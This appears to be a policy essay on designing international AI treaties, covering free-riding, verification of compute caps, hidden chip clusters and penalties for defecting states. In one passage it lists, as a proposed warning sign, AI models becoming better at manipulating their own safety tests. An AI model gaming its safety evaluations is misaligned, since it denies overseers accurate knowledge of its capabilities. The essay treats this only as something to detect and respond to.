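Members can avoid the conflict if they can make departure unprofitable in some other way. In the example, a state that leaves while the others carry on saves 3.5 units and loses the 1 unit it got from its own contribution, a net gain of 2.5. If the others also make up its share, it gains the full 3.5. They can do so without rewarding its departure as long as it loses more than 3.5 in some other way by leaving.

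Members of an AI agreement could give one another cheap computing time, early access to new models and help from trained evaluators. If a state left, the others would withdraw these benefits but keep testing their models and publishing warnings. People in that state would lose some commercial advantages but keep most of their protection. Some benefits provide both, however. Early access to a model that finds software flaws, for example, gives a software company a commercial advantage and helps protect a hospital's patients.

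### Terms that set obligations in advance

A participation threshold postpones everyone's main obligations until enough states have joined. Suppose the ten-state treaty binds nobody unless all ten ratify it. A state that refuses gets 0 instead of 6.5, so every state has a reason to ratify. But if one refuses, the other nine would gain 5.5 each by going ahead without it, so they will be tempted to lower the threshold. Barrett notes that most treaties end up with more parties than their thresholds require. He suspects thresholds usually help states coordinate rather than deter free-riding.

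When a treaty cannot take effect until particular states ratify it, each of those states has a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 listed states, and thirty years later it is still not in force. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, needed only eleven ratifications, from countries accounting for two thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controls, and it took effect in 1989.

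For a compute cap, a share of the world's compute is probably a better threshold for entry into force than a number of states. If Arden has 70% of the compute, Brenia 20%, Cove 8% and Dara 2%, a threshold of 75% would require Arden and either Brenia or Cove. Until the treaty enters into force, a state that had signed would have to avoid defeating its purpose but would not have to observe the cap. The threshold would protect members after a large state leaves only if the treaty provides for this.

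Matching commitments tie each party's effort to what the others do. In the ten-state example, a state that contributes alone loses 2.5. If three others have promised to contribute whenever it does, its decision produces four contributions instead of one, and it gains 0.5. But when one state stops contributing, the others' obligations shrink rather than grow to cover the shortfall.

A treaty can limit the damage by setting a minimum that each member must meet whatever the others do. Arden might promise to test every model before release, and to match the others' delays up to three months. If Brenia stopped delaying its models, Arden could release sooner but would still have to test. This fits the moral arguments fairly well. The fixed part covers Arden's duty not to endanger people, and the matched part covers a sacrifice that may achieve little if Arden makes it alone.

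Some treaties state who covers a defaulter's share. The European Stability Mechanism, a rescue fund euro-area governments created in 2012, can call on its members for capital. If one fails to pay, the fund makes a larger call on all of them. The defaulter still owes the money and may have to pay interest. When it settles the debt, the fund returns the extra money to the other members. No member's liability can exceed its portion of the fund's authorised capital.

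An AI inspectorate could copy these terms. If Brenia withheld its $30 million and the other three states split that amount in proportion to national income, Dara's bill would rise from $18 million to about $26 million, which might be too much for a poor country. Capping each state's increase would protect Dara, but the inspectorate would have to find the remaining money elsewhere or do less. The clause works best for money, since Arden can't test a model that Brenia refuses to hand over.

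Review clauses let members adjust their obligations together. After a defection, they might shorten a delay that now mainly helps the defector get ahead, or lower a cap because outsiders can now build dangerous models with less compute. Frequent reviews also give every member more chances to bargain for a lighter burden.

A withdrawal clause limits the burden a treaty can impose on a compliant party, because a party that finds the burden intolerable can leave. A notice period keeps the departing party bound a little longer and gives the others time to prepare. But withdrawal can also let a party avoid the penalty for breaking its commitments. Canada's emissions were well above its Kyoto Protocol target when it announced in 2011 that it was leaving, and by withdrawing it avoided the protocol's penalty for missing that target.

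### Payments to members and penalties for outsiders

Members can also pay others to join. In the ten-state example, each of the six states outside the coalition of four would lose 2.5 by joining, so the four would have to pay them slightly more than 15 in total. With all ten contributing, each of the original four would gain 6.5 and pay about 3.75, leaving it with about 2.75, compared with 0.5 when only the four contribute.

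This works only if the original four can't leave, because any one of them could get 9 by dropping out while the other nine carried on. So payments can turn a small coalition into a large one, but they need a core of states whose commitment doesn't depend on self-interest alone. Firm commitment invited free-riding when the coalition had no other tools, but here it makes the payments possible.

Members can instead penalize outsiders. Once four of the ten states had joined, a penalty of more than 2.5 on every outsider would persuade the other six to join. But the members must be willing to carry out the threat.

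The Montreal Protocol combined trade restrictions on non-parties with help for poorer countries that joined. Parties could not import the controlled chemicals from non-parties, and later could not export to them either. Poorer countries got an extra ten years to comply, and in 1990 the richer parties agreed to set up a fund to cover those countries' costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By the time Barrett wrote in 1998, nearly every country was a party and the most harmful chemicals were being phased out worldwide.

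The Montreal Protocol's trade ban also served members' interests because it kept production from moving to countries outside the protocol. Barrett points out that the Kyoto Protocol resembled the Montreal Protocol in several ways but had no comparable mechanism to deter free-riders.

But the ozone layer was an unusually favourable case. According to Barrett, the benefits of banning the chemicals exceeded the costs by so much that every industrial country would have wanted a ban even if no others joined. The protocol's designers had to bring in poorer countries and stop leakage, but they didn't have to persuade the richest countries to act against their own interests. The Montreal Protocol is therefore good evidence that payments and trade measures can enlarge a group of willing countries, but it offers little evidence that they can create one. The leading AI powers have not yet shown that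 they think strict limits on AI are in their own interest.

The economist William Nordhaus proposed a similar arrangement for the climate in his 2015 paper *Climate Clubs*. Club members would charge at least an agreed price for carbon emissions and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. He chose this over a tariff based on each product's emissions because it would be simpler and put more pressure on outsiders.

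Nordhaus modelled fifteen regions, carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a tonne, and tariffs of up to 10%. With no tariff, the club collapsed. At $25 a tonne, a tariff of a few per cent brought in all or nearly all the regions. At $100 a tonne, even the higher tariffs couldn't keep every region in the club, because joining was too expensive. The threat of a tariff was credible because a modest tariff tends to benefit the countries that impose it and harm their trading partners.

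These results assume that outsiders don't retaliate. Nordhaus wanted to change trade law to forbid retaliation, but a government angry enough to stay out of the club might ignore that rule too. The club also needs some large economies to start it, since a tariff in a small market gives outsiders little reason to change policy.

For AI, the bigger problem is that an outsider may hope to gain more than a tariff would take away. If Brenia sells the members $200 billion of goods a year, a 3% tariff raises at most $6 billion from its exports. A government that thinks a lead in AI will decide the next war won't give up that lead to avoid the tariff. Denying it advanced chips is a more promising penalty, because this also makes the lead harder to win. Most proposals for AI treaties rely on this penalty, which resembles the Montreal Protocol's ban on trade in controlled chemicals more than Nordhaus's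 tariff.

### A treaty to stop superintelligence

Researchers have been drafting such treaties for several years. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, borrowing from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a more detailed draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. This draft aims to halt progress, possibly for decades, towards AI that is substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks.

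The draft treaty bans training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations need approval and monitoring. Parties must keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored facility. They must also stop research that would make AI more capable or easier to train in secret.

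The draft isn't designed to work unless both the United States and China join. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused together without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years. If either country stayed out, the remaining members would be giving up their own AI development for a short delay.

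If a less powerful state stays out, members must still keep to the halt. They must deny that state AI chips and the equipment to make them, and must help with, or at least not obstruct, other members' reasonable efforts to stop it. The draft encourages members to help detect dangerous projects there but doesn't require it. Members therefore take on extra work because of the outsider, but don't immediately have to accept stricter limits on their own AI.

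Stricter limits may come later. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. At that pace, an outsider could in three years match today's 10^24-operation model with about 4 × 10^22 operations. The draft provides for a review conference every three years, and its technical body can change the thresholds sooner. Members might then have to monitor much smaller clusters, including some that ordinary companies and universities use. They would be doing extra work to make up for outsiders, which none of them would have agreed to do separately.

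The draft discourages withdrawal by requiring a departing state to give up the hardware it would need to compete in an AI race. The exit clause is much like the INF Treaty's, but with twelve months' notice instead of six. During that year, the state must hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable. After leaving, it remains subject to "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks to military strikes on AI hardware.

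A state intent on racing to develop AI might not follow the treaty's terms. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They suggest stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips. These options would make withdrawal harder but also give each government more reason to refuse to sign.

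In a later post, the MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that the agreement can succeed without universal membership, but accepts that outsiders create problems for members. Members have to monitor them, which is a particular burden for small countries with little intelligence capacity. Outsiders may also attract researchers, and their companies can undercut members' companies, which then lobby their own governments not to join.

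The team argues that outsiders can do little without advanced chips. American companies design most of these chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine needed to produce them. An outsider's existing chips would gradually wear out. Members could also ban imports of its AI services and offer those that join supervised access to computing power for safe uses. Richer members would help cover poorer members' costs, and the founders would do much of the monitoring in the early years, when it is most expensive.

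This argument is reasonable for a state that depends on others for chips, but much weaker for a major power that makes its own. The team says it is vital that countries with very large numbers of advanced chips join. China is trying to replicate each step of the chip supply chain, though its progress has been slow so far. The more it succeeds, the less it will lose by staying out of the treaty or leaving it.

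The provisions on force raise a different objection. Members promise not to treat Protective Actions as aggression, but an outsider has made no such promise and keeps all its rights under international law. Scher and colleagues appeal to the right of self-defence, which the United Nations Charter recognises "if an armed attack occurs". States that accept acting earlier usually require an attack to be imminent, and a training run is not obviously an armed attack or a sign that one is imminent. Bombing the data centres of a nuclear-armed state could also start a war as terrible as what the treaty was meant to prevent.

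Other critics object to the halt itself. Amodei, for example, calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their plan doesn't yet exist. They also concede that it would forgo useful AI, give up America's lead and create some openings for authoritarian abuse, but they think racing is worse. Whether they are right depends largely on how likely superintelligence is to be catastrophic, which experts disagree widely about.

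### Proposals that can start with fewer states

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes letting development continue under regulation. An International AI Agency would certify countries that properly regulate their frontier developers. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, uncertified countries could not import the most advanced chips. Belfield considers chips easier to control than nuclear materials because many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while each item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between six and 59 manufacturers.

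Under Belfield's plan, if a major power stays out, members must keep regulating their own developers and refuse to sell that power advanced chips. They don't have to regulate more strictly to compensate. The plan depends on frontier AI continuing to need enormous amounts of compute, and Belfield says it would be much less compelling otherwise.

Withholding chips also gives China no reason to join, because American export controls already restrict its access to them. The threat would become an incentive only if Washington promised to relax the controls in return for verified regulation, which many American politicians would probably oppose.

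Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" puts more emphasis on rewards. As *Sharing the AI Windfall* describes it, members of a coalition probably led by the United States would regulate AI at home, prevent dangerous capabilities from spreading, and share benefits that "compensate for the burdens associated with regulation". The coalition could begin without China. Members with the most to share would also have to offer others benefits to get them to join.

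*Sharing the AI Windfall* argues that ordinary benefits are unlikely to persuade a rival to give up an advanced AI programme. China might fear that the United States would take the concession and later keep the technology to itself. The United States might therefore have to share real power, such as a say in how its most advanced models are used. It could make its promises more credible by moving in small, reversible steps or by placing valuable assets in escrow, which it would forfeit if it broke the agreement. These methods might stop working if advanced AI made one country so strong that it could break any promise with little consequence.

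In the ten-state example, payments could support a large coalition only if the states making them were sure to stay. O'Keefe's coalition would similarly depend on the United States, and a change of president could end the payments. Smaller members would then bear the regulatory burden without compensation.

Shlomit Wagman, who chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, proposes in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that the two countries agree on warning signs that would trigger specified slowdowns. The signs might include AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, models becoming better at manipulating their own safety tests, or an unusual jump in the use of computing power. Development would slow before a dangerous capability arrived, with no permanent limit on its pace.

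Wagman argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. On that reasoning, if China refused to join, American developers would not have to slow down when a warning sign appeared. They would still have a moral duty not to release models they knew to be dangerous. Of these proposals, hers requires the least of compliant parties when a major power stays out.

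Wagman (2026), in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, doesn't think an agreement between the two powers would be enough. She calls for a broader coalition, such as the G20, modelled on the FATF. Expert panels would assess both states and companies. Those that complied would gain trust and market access, and the rest would face rising costs.

The FATF shows that such pressure can work without formal sanctions. It keeps a "grey list" of countries that are working with it to fix weaknesses in their controls. According to U4, an anti-corruption research centre, the FATF doesn't ask anyone to penalise these countries, but banks and donors may see them as risky and pull back. Many countries leave the list within five years.

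U4 adds that the effects can hurt poorer countries that rely on foreign aid the most. For AI, the pressure would need to work on the richest and most powerful states, whose models and chips other countries want to buy. Responsible AI Institute's *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a model for the G7* also reports criticism that the FATF imposes too many requirements and reacts slowly to new criminal methods. Such delays would be a serious flaw in an agreement whose members are supposed to slow down as soon as a warning sign appears.

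## Who detects and punishes defection, and who pays

The threat of losing chips or market access deters cheating only if somebody detects the cheating and is willing to punish it. The complying parties have to do both, so a defector creates work for them even if nobody takes over its share of the testing.

### What inspectors can check

Most schemes start with declarations, in which data-centre owners and developers report what chips they have and how they use them. Self-reporting doesn't replace outside checks (UN brief on verifying frontier AI, 2025). *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides those checks into four questions: whether the developer did what it declared, whether that work followed the rules, whether the known data centres did anything else, and whether there are data centres that nobody declared. A cheat will exploit whichever question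 the inspectors answer worst, which limits how well the whole scheme can work.

Some commitments need fewer checks than others.

| Commitment | What the other parties need to establish |
|---|---|
| A cap on how many chips a state owns | It has no undeclared clusters |
| A cap on the size of training runs | The same, and its known data centres did only what their owners declared |
| A duty to test every frontier model | All of the above, and the developer tested the same model that it uses or releases |

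Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to gather the evidence. Three depend on people: protected whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. States could start using these with little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government that involved only a few loyal people. The other three are technical. Security features in chips could record what the chips do, network taps could intercept the data they exchange, and sensors such as power meters could show whether they did more work than their owner declared. Until engineers improve these methods substantially, a determined state could probably get around all three.

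Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think physical inspections could begin immediately. Inspectors would count the chips in each data centre and install cameras to check that none were removed. Most of the other methods they review need years of research first. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes, somewhat more hopefully, that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

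Some newer work tries to reduce how much the two sides must trust each other's equipment. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a data centre and the outside world instead of each chip. This would provide evidence about how a known cluster is working, but the proposal doesn't deal with undeclared ones. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (November 2026), Shih, Song and other Chinese and Western researchers discuss approaches based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. They find that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research, testing and consultation with officials and industry.

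Each side also needs an institution that can do the checking. Asia Society reports that many Chinese agencies have a stake in AI safety but that Beijing has no body with clear authority to evaluate frontier risks.

A state could reasonably promise to declare its large data centres and let inspectors count the chips, but it couldn't yet promise to prove what every chip had done.

### What could escape notice

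Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that as dangerous AI comes to need less compute, inspectors will fail first at finding hidden data centres. Inspectors can monitor known chips individually and track new ones from the few factories that make them, but they have to find a hidden data centre before they can monitor it.

The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. That number is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

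A cluster equivalent to 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that is usually visible in satellite images. A program that searched such images found every data centre above that size in its test sample and missed all the smaller ones. The cooling for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. If a state hides its chips, Koopmanschap and Barten don't think outsiders can rule out clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Their estimates come from public research, and intelligence agencies may do better.

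How much a hidden cluster matters depends on the limit. The table uses an assumed rate of 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, about 40% of an H100's rated speed.

| Hidden chips | Time to train with 10^24 operations | Time to train with 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 10 months |

Brenia's secret run of 10^27 operations would need a very large cluster to finish within a year, which the other parties would have a fair chance of finding. But a thousand chips running for a month could reach the 10^24 limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, and no satellite could pick out the smallest clusters that the draft would monitor. Compliant parties therefore give up more under a strict limit and can be less sure that everyone else is complying.

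Tracking chips from the factory helps with this. Scher and Thiergart prefer it to searching for secret data centres, partly because several small ones can increasingly work together on one training run. Tracking helps less with chips that left the factory before it began.

### How sure a party should be before it acts

Suppose Arden thinks there is a 5% chance that Brenia is cheating. Arden's monitoring system raises an alarm 90% of the time if Brenia is cheating and 10% of the time if it isn't. In 1,000 such cases, Brenia would be cheating in 50, and the system would raise 45 alarms. In the other 950, it would raise 95 false alarms. Since 45 of the 140 alarms would be real, the chance that Brenia is cheating after one alarm is about 32%.

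A second, independent alarm would follow in about 40 of the 45 real cases and about 10 of the 95 false ones, which raises the chance of cheating to 81%. The odds of cheating start at 1 to 19, and each alarm multiplies them by nine, giving 9 to 19 after the first and 81 to 19 after the second.

The second alarm adds this much only if it has a separate cause. If two power meters share a faulty supply, the fault may set off both, and the chance stays near 32%. A whistleblower and a power meter are a better pair because their alarms are less likely to share a cause.

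The conclusion a government draws from an alarm also depends on how likely it thought defection was beforehand. A Council on Foreign Relations article describes China's willingness to make and keep robust AI safety commitments as low. An American official who shared that view might start with a 30% estimate that China is defecting and reach 79% after a single alarm. Chinese officials may be just as suspicious of Washington. Two governments can therefore disagree in good faith about what the same evidence justifies.

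How sure Arden needs to be depends on what it plans to do. Let *h* be the harm its response would do if Brenia is innocent, and *b* the benefit if Brenia is guilty. Arden should act only if the chance of cheating is greater than

*h*/(*h* + *b*).

Here are some invented values.

| Arden's response | Harm if Brenia is innocent | Benefit if Brenia is cheating | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
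| Ask for an explanation | 1 | 19 | 5% |
| Inspect the suspected site | 1 | 4 | 20% |
| Stop selling Brenia chips | 9 | 3 | 75% |
| Exceed the compute cap itself | 9 | 1 | 90% |

With these values, one alarm justifies an inspection and two justify stopping chip sales, but even two don't justify breaking the cap. Breaking the cap requires the most confidence in Brenia's guilt because it endangers people in every country and may do little to restrain Brenia. Defensive work, such as fixing software flaws in hospitals, requires almost none, since it helps even if Brenia is innocent.

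Baker and colleagues suggest a similar sequence for ambiguous findings. The inspectors would first ask for clarification, then concentrate their checks on the suspicious site, and finally demand more intrusive access. In extreme cases they could demand that the suspect switch off some of its chips during the investigation. The other parties could also impose a partial penalty, so that nobody could cheat through a series of small, deniable violations. The first questions might go through the US-China incident channel, though neither government has said it will use the channel this way.

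False alarms also accumulate. If inspectors check an honest party every month with a 10% false-alarm rate, there is a 72% chance of at least one alarm in a year, so a treaty that punished every alarm would soon punish an innocent party. A forced pause is also expensive, and after one alarm there is a 68% chance that the pausing party has done nothing wrong. It would be fair for the common budget to compensate that party afterwards.

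Even strong evidence of a violation may not show who is responsible, because a company might have broken the rules without its government's knowledge. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud providers and governments to report violations they discover. Under such a rule, a government that stays silent about a large violation on its territory looks complicit.

### Making one's own compliance visible

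Like either firm in the assurance game, a careful state may relax its precautions if it can't tell that its rival is careful too. If Arden secretly keeps to the cap, it lowers its own risk but gives Brenia no reason to do the same, and it leaves Cove and Dara to pay for finding out whether it is complying. A party that wants others to rely on its promise therefore seems to owe them some evidence that it is keeping that promise.

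Joining a treaty is voluntary, and asking a member for evidence isn't accusing it of a crime, so the presumption of innocence need not apply. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, and that a treaty can make the refusal itself a breach.

The stronger objection is that inspectors may learn secrets, so the duty should depend on how sensitive the information is. A list of data centres is less sensitive than a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, which was surely at least as hard as sharing a list of data centres.

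For more sensitive matters, amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI* recommends that the parties agree on a narrow set of claims that outsiders can check while weights and training data stay private. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* adds that modern cryptography can already prove that something happened without revealing the weights or the data. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted confidential testing with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break current versions of this technology, so states have some reason not to trust it with their most valuable models yet.

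Companies could also check each other. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. Public models are easy to test because rivals can already use them.

A party under suspicion owes the others more evidence that it is complying. If Arden loses 5,000 chips in transit, the others can't tell whether it lost them or moved them to a secret data centre. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, call this the "missing chips problem". They suggest designing chips that stop working without a current licence, so that Arden could show the missing ones were useless. They also suggest that a known defector could rebuild trust by accepting more intrusive inspections for a time. That seems fair, since the defector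 created the need for the extra inspections.

### Why the speed of detection matters

Cheating doesn't pay if

*pF* > *g*,

where *p* is the chance of detection, *F* is the penalty and *g* is the gain from cheating. Suppose a secret training run is worth $10 billion to Brenia. If the chance of detection is 90%, a penalty of just over $11 billion is enough to deter it. If the chance is 20%, the penalty has to exceed $50 billion. If Brenia also thinks there is only an even chance that the others will go through with the penalty, both figures double.

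The formula assumes that the others can still punish Brenia once they catch it, as a government usually can with a tax cheat. But a state that cheats on an AI treaty may gain such a lead that it no longer cares about lost trade, and then no penalty is large enough. The others therefore need to detect the run while they can still stop it or catch up.

Aarne and Petrie build this into a model with two rival powers. Each gets a value of 1 if both keep the agreement. If one defects, the other eventually notices and the race resumes. Winning the race is worth *W*, and losing it is worth nothing. The race ends in catastrophe with probability *d*, which is also worth nothing to either side. If *w* is the first defector's chance of winning when there is no catastrophe, neither side gains by defecting as long as

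*W*(1 − *d*)*w* < 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 (*W*) and *d* is 10%, the agreement is stable as long as the defector's chance of winning (*w*) is below 74%. With fast detection, *w* stays near 50% because the other side starts racing almost immediately, but it rises the longer the defector has to build a lead. If *W* is 2, the limit falls to 56%, which leaves very little time to catch the defector.

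In the model, defeat by a rival is as bad as a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie concede that this is unrealistic and may make defection look less tempting than it is. If losing were worth 0.5 instead of nothing, the limit in the first example would drop from 74% to about 61%. Fast detection would still make the agreement stable, but with less room for error.

The model also suggests that chips which enforce the rules automatically could make an agreement less stable. If Brenia found a way to unlock its own chips, Arden's would stay locked while Brenia pulled ahead. With inspections alone, Arden could respond at once, but if the agreement collapsed, both sides would have many unrestricted chips ready for a dangerous race.

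In this model, as in Barrett's coalitions, the threat that deters defection is that the others will stop holding back too. A trade or chip penalty can deter defection without reducing anyone's safety work, but somebody has to bear the cost.

### Who bears the cost of penalties

Suppose Arden, Cove and Dara can each join in a penalty against Brenia. Joining costs a state $3 billion in trade, but each state that joins makes future cheating less likely, which is worth $2 billion to each of the three. If all three join, each gains $6 billion and loses $3 billion, for a net gain of $3 billion. A state that stays out while the other two join gains $4 billion and loses nothing. All three may therefore stay out, even though each has kept the treaty. This is second-order free-riding. Punishing the states that stay out raises the same problem, since someone has to pay for that as well.

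Baker and colleagues observe that penalties have "mutual costs" and would ideally deter violations without anyone having to impose them. But penalties don't deter a state that expects the others to decide they are too expensive to impose. People in laboratory games often pay to punish free-riders, but a government has to justify the expense to its voters.

Different penalties put the burden on different people.

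| Penalty | Who imposes it | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | The few countries in the chip supply chain | Chip companies, and ordinary users in the target country |
| Throttling trade | A large trading partner | Its exporters and consumers, and workers in the target country |
| Retaliation under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules | The state that won the dispute | Its importers, and exporters in the target country |
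| Referral to the UN Security Council | All UN members, if the Council orders sanctions | The target and its main trading partners |

American chip controls provide the most evidence, although they are not a response to a broken AI agreement. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026) describes how the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD resume sales of advanced chips to China in August 2025 in return for 15% of the revenue. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, discussed possible sales of $15 billion for Nvidia's H20 chip. The Treasury's share would be $2.25 billion, so the government had a financial reason to relax the controls. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) attributes the change in policy to fear of trade disruption.

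Washington then tightened the controls again with its November 2026 rule on remote access to chips (KSL, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). The rule gives the Commerce Secretary wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards (Wang, 2026, *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting*). In *Recursive Self-Denial*, Rhodium Group describes a choice between bargaining with China over the controls and enforcing them robustly, and expects something in between. A penalty that governments can trade away deters less, because a defector can hope to negotiate its removal.

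Some companies in the enforcing country may gain from enforcement. According to a column in The Washington Times, some American AI companies lobby to keep chips out of China because they fear Chinese competition. The target country can reduce its dependence on the restricted imports. Chinese regulators, for example, have told companies not to buy Nvidia chips.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China won't accept a deal to pace AI development that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be prepared to throttle trade to bring about a mutual one. A government could make the same threat against a member that cheats. Throttling trade would be more powerful than a chip ban alone, but it would hurt many people with no connection to AI.

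American soybean farmers experienced something like this in the tariff dispute of 2025. ICAS (2025) reports that in August they wrote to President Trump that "farmers cannot survive a prolonged trade dispute with our largest customer". The following month, ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* quoted a Reuters report that they were losing billions of dollars in sales while South American suppliers filled the gap. If the dispute had been about enforcing an AI treaty, South Americans would have profited from these extra sales while also sharing in the safety the treaty provided.

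The WTO leaves retaliation to the government that brought the complaint. If a country loses a case and doesn't comply, the winner can ask for permission to raise trade barriers roughly equivalent to the harm it suffered. This doesn't help a small country much. Antigua and Barbuda won a case against American restrictions on online gambling, and in 2007 WTO arbitrators let it retaliate by up to $21 million a year, which the United States could easily ignore. Brazil had more leverage in a dispute over cotton subsidies. In 2010 the United States agreed to pay about $147 million a year to support Brazilian cotton farmers, and Brazil held off retaliating. An AI treaty that relied on this method would protect Arden much better than Dara.

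The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) separates detection from punishment. Its inspectors look for violations of nuclear safeguards, and its board reports serious cases to the UN Security Council. If the Council then orders sanctions, every UN member must apply them, which reduces second-order free-riding. But the process can be slow. The board reported Iran in February 2006, and the Council didn't impose sanctions until that December. A ten-month delay would be long enough for 100,000 hidden chips to complete a training run of 10^27 operations.

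The United States and China are permanent members of the UN Security Council and can veto sanctions against themselves. An AI inspectorate could still report their violations, but it would have to rely on other states to respond voluntarily. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open what should happen after a violation is detected, and none of the existing models provides an answer when the violator is a great power.

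### Whether compliant parties owe enforcement

If Brenia stops testing, Arden can't make up for it by testing its own models twice, but it may be able to make Brenia start again. Enforcement also makes defection less attractive, which avoids the moral hazard that troubles Chahboun. Even someone who agrees with Miller that the remaining injustice is the defector's responsibility could accept enforcement, because its purpose is to make the defector do its part.

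Helping to enforce a treaty may be part of a state's fair share rather than extra effort. A state that benefits from deterrence but won't contribute to it is free-riding on the states that do. If the treaty assigns each member a role in imposing penalties, carrying out that role is part of the member's share.

But penalties can fail or backfire. An export ban may hardly affect a state that makes its own chips, and a powerful state may retaliate or race harder. Enforcers may also punish the wrong state. Defensive work has none of these problems. If Arden has $1 billion to spend and doubts that a penalty would change Brenia's behaviour, it should probably spend it on defence.

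Another objection is that penalties hurt people who didn't defect. Baker and colleagues point out that chip controls affect harmless uses as well as the military ones they target. A hospital in Brenia may lose computing power because of a secret project its doctors never heard of, and a soybean farmer in Arden may lose a customer.

This objection counts heavily against broad penalties, but it doesn't rule out all penalties, because an untested model also endangers people who haven't defected. Refusing to sell more chips to Brenia's frontier developers withholds something they would use to increase the danger. Restricting all trade puts pressure on Brenia's government by making life worse for its people, who may have little influence over it. Better verification would also help, because if inspectors could confirm how exported chips were being used, Arden could keep supplying the hospital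 and cut off only the secret project.

The duty to enforce is therefore strongest where it requires the least sacrifice. Every compliant party should share its evidence of cheating, unless that would expose a source it needs to protect. Every party should also refuse to sell a defector what the others are withholding, because a single willing supplier can make the others' restraint pointless. It is harder to show that a state must accept heavy losses to punish a defector, especially if the state is poor or the penalty is unlikely to work.

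The parties can make heavier penalties fairer by sharing the losses. Suppose Arden gives up $3.5 billion in chip sales to Brenia. If Arden, Cove and Dara divide the loss in proportion to national income, Arden bears $2.5 billion, Dara $0.9 billion and Cove $0.1 billion. The UN Charter is only a weak precedent, since a state harmed by carrying out the Security Council's measures has a right to consult the Council but no right to payment. Dara could reasonably refuse to pay $0.9 billion and still do its part by preventing anyone from reselling chips to Brenia through its ports.

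## Whether restraint by some leads others to restrain themselves

Export bans and tariffs are meant to change a defector's behaviour by threat. Compliant parties may also influence others by example, as Amodei hopes Anthropic will do by delaying its next model. The moral-hazard objection is that some parties will instead do less because others do more. Researchers have studied this question mostly with students, voters and simulated firms, which differ from governments and AI companies in ways that affect the answer.

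### How people respond to what others give

Some people contribute to a joint effort whatever others do, out of altruism or because giving feels good. Conditional cooperators contribute more when others do. Gächter (2007), in *Conditional Cooperation*, adds that conditional cooperators act on what they believe others are doing, so restraint kept secret can't influence them.

In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) measured how common conditional cooperators are. They put 44 students in Zurich into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens to keep or put into a shared project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four members, so a student who put one in lost 0.6 while the other three gained 0.4 each. If all four gave everything, each finished with 32 tokens instead of 20.

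Each student chose a contribution and filled in a table showing how much they would give if the other three gave an average of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 20. A die roll determined whose table would count, so everyone had a reason to answer seriously. The students played only once and anonymously, so they had no reputation to protect.

Half of the 44 students gave more when the others gave more. Another 13 gave nothing, however much the others gave. Six roughly matched the others up to an average of 10 tokens, but above that they gave less as the others gave more. The remaining three fitted none of these patterns.

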